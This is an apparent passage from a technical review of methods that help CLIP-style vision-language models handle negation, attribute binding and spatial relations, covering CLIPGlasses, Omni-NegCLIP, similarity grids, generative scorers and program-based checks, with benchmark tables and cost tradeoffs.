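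### Repairs for negation

Two methods from 2026 try to make "no cone" work. CLIPGlasses, which *Not Just What's There* introduces, leaves CLIP's weights alone and subtracts a penalty from its score:

$$s = u\cdot v - \lambda\,\max(u\cdot v_{\text{neg}},\,0)$$

Here v_neg represents what the caption excludes. One small network estimates it from CLIP's text encoder, and another sets the penalty's strength λ, between 0 and 1, from the caption and the image. A classifier switches the penalty off when it detects no negation. In the toy example with λ = 0.5, the penalty lowers the score of the picture with the cone from 0.91 to 0.71, below that of the correct picture, but the other two wrong pictures still tie with the correct one.

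CLIPGlasses assigns a lower λ to weaker negations. When a language model rewrote captions with "no", "not any", "appears to be absent" and "may not be", λ fell in that order. The method hardly affects ordinary recognition, lowering ImageNet accuracy from 53.9% to 53.3%.

Its accuracy depends heavily on the test. After training on CC-Neg, which pairs each true caption with a false negated version, it scored 96.6% on held-out CC-Neg items. It scored 34.5% on NegBench's four-way questions about COCO photographs, and 35.9% when trained on 5,000 COCO images instead. Guessing gives 25%, and the better-supported figure for plain CLIP is 39%. *Not Just What's There* adds that negations of things one can't see, such as "not authentic", remain a problem for all current methods.

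*Omni-NegCLIP* explains why training on CC-Neg carries over so badly. The negated captions in CC-Neg are all false, as in CREPE's negation test, so an encoder can do well by giving low scores to captions that contain "no". It would then wrongly give a low score to a description like "no cone", whose negation is meant to be true.

Omni-NegCLIP trains on both false and true negations. It pushes each image away from captions that wrongly say something in it is absent, and pulls it towards captions that correctly say something is absent. A further term keeps the plain caption and its correct negated version apart, so that the text encoder can't satisfy the other terms by ignoring the negation. Training changes only the first six of the text encoder's twelve layers and its final projection, because early layers learned negation better in separate trials. CoN-CLIP trained only on false negations,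 and NegationCLIP, from Park and colleagues, on true ones. The scores below are for CLIP ViT-B/32.

| | CC-Neg, negation false (%) | NegRefCOCOg, negation true (%) | COCO retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.7 | 55.2 | 41.7 |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6 | 64.6 | 48.9 |

Omni-NegCLIP reports gains of "up to 52.65%" and "12.50%", which are relative to CLIP's scores rather than percentage points. On true negations, the kind a description needs, its ViT-B/32 model gained about seven points and still chose the wrong picture in over a third of cases. Its only test of general ability was COCO retrieval, which improved, so a loss in ordinary classification like NegCLIP's would have gone unnoticed.

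Both methods do less well on true negations than one would hope. Pokhrel and colleagues' simpler method, which scores the excluded object separately, did far better than CLIPGlasses on NegBench's questions, though with a different version of CLIP. It therefore makes sense to handle negation outside the encoder.

### Keeping the encoder and changing the comparison

Before CLIP produces its two final vectors, it has a vector for each word and each image patch. Kang and colleagues keep the encoders frozen, compute the cosine similarity between each word and each patch, arrange the results in a grid, and train a two-layer convolutional network to turn the grid into a score.

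The toy interpreter shows what the grid preserves. Let each picture have two patches, one for each object, and ignore the cone:

| | Correct picture, left patch | Correct picture, right patch | Colours exchanged, left patch | Colours exchanged, right patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| cube | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| sphere | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

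"Red" and "cube" match the same patch in the correct picture but different patches in the other. The grid also records that the cube is on the left, so it contains enough information to score both the colours and the direction.

A simple way to score a grid is to average each word's best match among the patches. This gives 0.71 for both pictures, because every word matches some patch well. The result is still a bag-of-words score, but it takes more computation. Keeping more vectors helps only if the scorer checks whether the right words match in the same place.

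Kang and colleagues' network learned to do some of this, but a small transformer given the same grids learned hardly any of it. Miranda and colleagues match image regions with caption segments, which makes the agreement in location explicit.

Scoring a description from a grid still keeps words as the only route for information about a new concept, provided that the builder fixes the scorer before introducing that concept. The grid takes more storage and arithmetic. CLIP ViT-B/32 cuts a picture into 49 patches, so the system has to keep 49 vectors per picture instead of one and compare them with up to 77 tokens. That is at most 3,773 cosines for each picture and description, which still takes little compute next to running the encoders. The output of the convolutional network is also no longer a cosine and has no fixed range, so a threshold for it has to come from labelled data.

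### Asking a generative model

A generative vision-language model receives the picture and the text together. A builder can ask it whether the picture fits the description and use the probability of a "yes" answer as the score. If the description mentions a cube, the model can use that to locate the cube in the picture and check its colour, which two encoders working separately can't do.

In a fairly controlled comparison, Pham and colleagues trained LLaVA, a system that connects an image encoder to a language model, with SigLIP's frozen image encoder. They then compared LLaVA's answers with SigLIP's cosine similarity scores.

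| | SugarCrepe swaps (%) | SugarCrepe, word added (%) | SugarCrepe++ swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, cosine | 65.8 | 86.5 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA with SigLIP's image encoder | 77.0 | 85.0 | 55.4 |
| C²LIP, cosine | 75.2 | 93.3 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA with C²LIP's image encoder | 78.5 | 85.0 | 57.8 |

The 75.2% for C²LIP comes from this comparison, while the figure in the paper's main results is 73.1%. With the same image encoder, the generative scorer gained 11 points on SugarCrepe's swaps and 7 on the stricter ones. This suggests that much of the failure lies in how images and captions are compared, although LLaVA also has a language model whose own training affects which captions it scores as plausible. But LLaVA still failed on more than 40% of the stricter swaps, and retraining the encoder helped nearly as much.

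Stronger generative models do much better on clean binding tests. The three generative models in *Auto-Comp* handled three colours almost as well as two, and GPT-4.1 had a far higher group score on Winoground than SigLIP. The Winoground result matters more for classifiers because the group score includes choosing the right image for each caption. Such a model would probably interpret "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" roughly as written. These comparisons don't test negation, so "and no cone" would need a separate test.

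### Splitting the description

Instead of relying on one model to read the whole sentence, a builder can translate it into a program. The example becomes

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big[\text{redcube}(x)\wedge\text{bluesphere}(y)\wedge\text{left}(x,y)\big]\wedge\neg\,\exists z\,\text{cone}(z)$$

In words, some object x is a red cube, some object y is a blue sphere, x is to the left of y, and no object z is a cone. A detector proposes the objects and an encoder checks each one. The program compares the objects' horizontal positions and handles "and" and "no" itself.

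Scoring "a red cube" and "a blue sphere" against the whole picture gains the program nothing, because in the toy both phrases score 0.71 whether or not the colours are swapped. The program has to crop the picture so that the encoder scores each object separately. This works because CLIP rarely mislabels a coloured shape that is alone in the picture.

The parts must also refer to the same objects. If a picture has a green cube on the left, a blue sphere in the middle and a red cube on the right, separate questions about whether it contains a red cube, a blue sphere, and a cube to the left of a sphere would all get the answer yes. The description is still false, because the red cube is to the right of the sphere. The variable x prevents this error by requiring the same object to pass both the colour check and the position check.

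Errors accumulate across the checks. If a correct picture must pass four checks, and each succeeds independently 95% of the time, the program accepts the picture 81% of the time. Missing an object has the opposite effect in the last check. If the detector misses a cone, the program accepts a picture it should reject, and small or hidden cones are especially likely to cause this error. But the builder can see which check failed and improve it, which is impossible with a single cosine.

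Kang and colleagues note that most existing systems of this kind still rely on a CLIP-like model for the individual checks. These systems therefore have the same weaknesses with parts, states and numbers as that model, even if their logic is perfect. Pham and colleagues object that a system by Assouel and colleagues leaves most of the binding problem to a language model, which first splits the caption into objects and relations.

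For a text-bottleneck classifier, that is largely acceptable, because the language model receives only the sentence and handles grammar well. But the reader needs to see both the program and the sentence, because the translation can be wrong or can resolve an ambiguity in the sentence. For example, "left" in the program means left in the picture, while the writer may have meant the left-hand side of a person facing the camera.

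### What a better reader costs

A dual encoder processes each image and each sentence once. For a million images and 100 candidate descriptions, it makes 1,000,100 encodings and then computes only dot products. A generative model has to process each image-description pair, which takes 100 million runs of a much larger model. Kang and colleagues mention this advantage of CLIP, and it is decisive for searching large collections.

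A classifier that learns from a few examples needs 40 interpreter runs to score ten candidate sentences on four pictures, then one run for each new image. This is practical for a few thousand images. For a large collection, CLIP can first select pictures that match "a red cube and a blue sphere", and the slower interpreter can then judge only those. The CLIP query leaves out the negation because mentioning cones would attract pictures of them. Any picture that CLIP misses is lost, so its threshold should be low.

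The probability of a yes has a natural threshold at one half, which a cosine lacks. But it isn't automatically calibrated, and a model that tends to say yes may give 0.7 to pictures that fit the description only half the time. A program needs a threshold for every detector, but its builder can set the one for "cone" on any labelled pictures with and without cones and reuse it in other descriptions, without needing examples of the new concept to set it.

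A stronger interpreter can also make the explanation less informative without lowering accuracy. "An edible mushroom" might classify photographs well if the interpreter can recognize species and has learned which ones are poisonous. The bottleneck is intact, because everything the classifier learned from the examples still passes through those three words. But the reader learns nothing about the caps, gills or colours that decide each case, because that information was already in the interpreter. A search that rewards only accuracy will favour such names over visual descriptions whenever the interpreter has learned what the names mean.

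Knowledge of what usually happens is a separate source of error. If a preference for plausible sentences adds the same amount to every picture's score, it can't change how pictures rank for a fixed description, though it can still bias the search for a description. A bias that varies with the picture does change the ranking. For instance, an interpreter that detects a mug and a table, but can't clearly determine where the mug is, may default to placing it on the table. It will then give the right answer for nearly every ordinary photograph but fail when the mug is under the table. CLIP fails in much the same way, but with less confidence.
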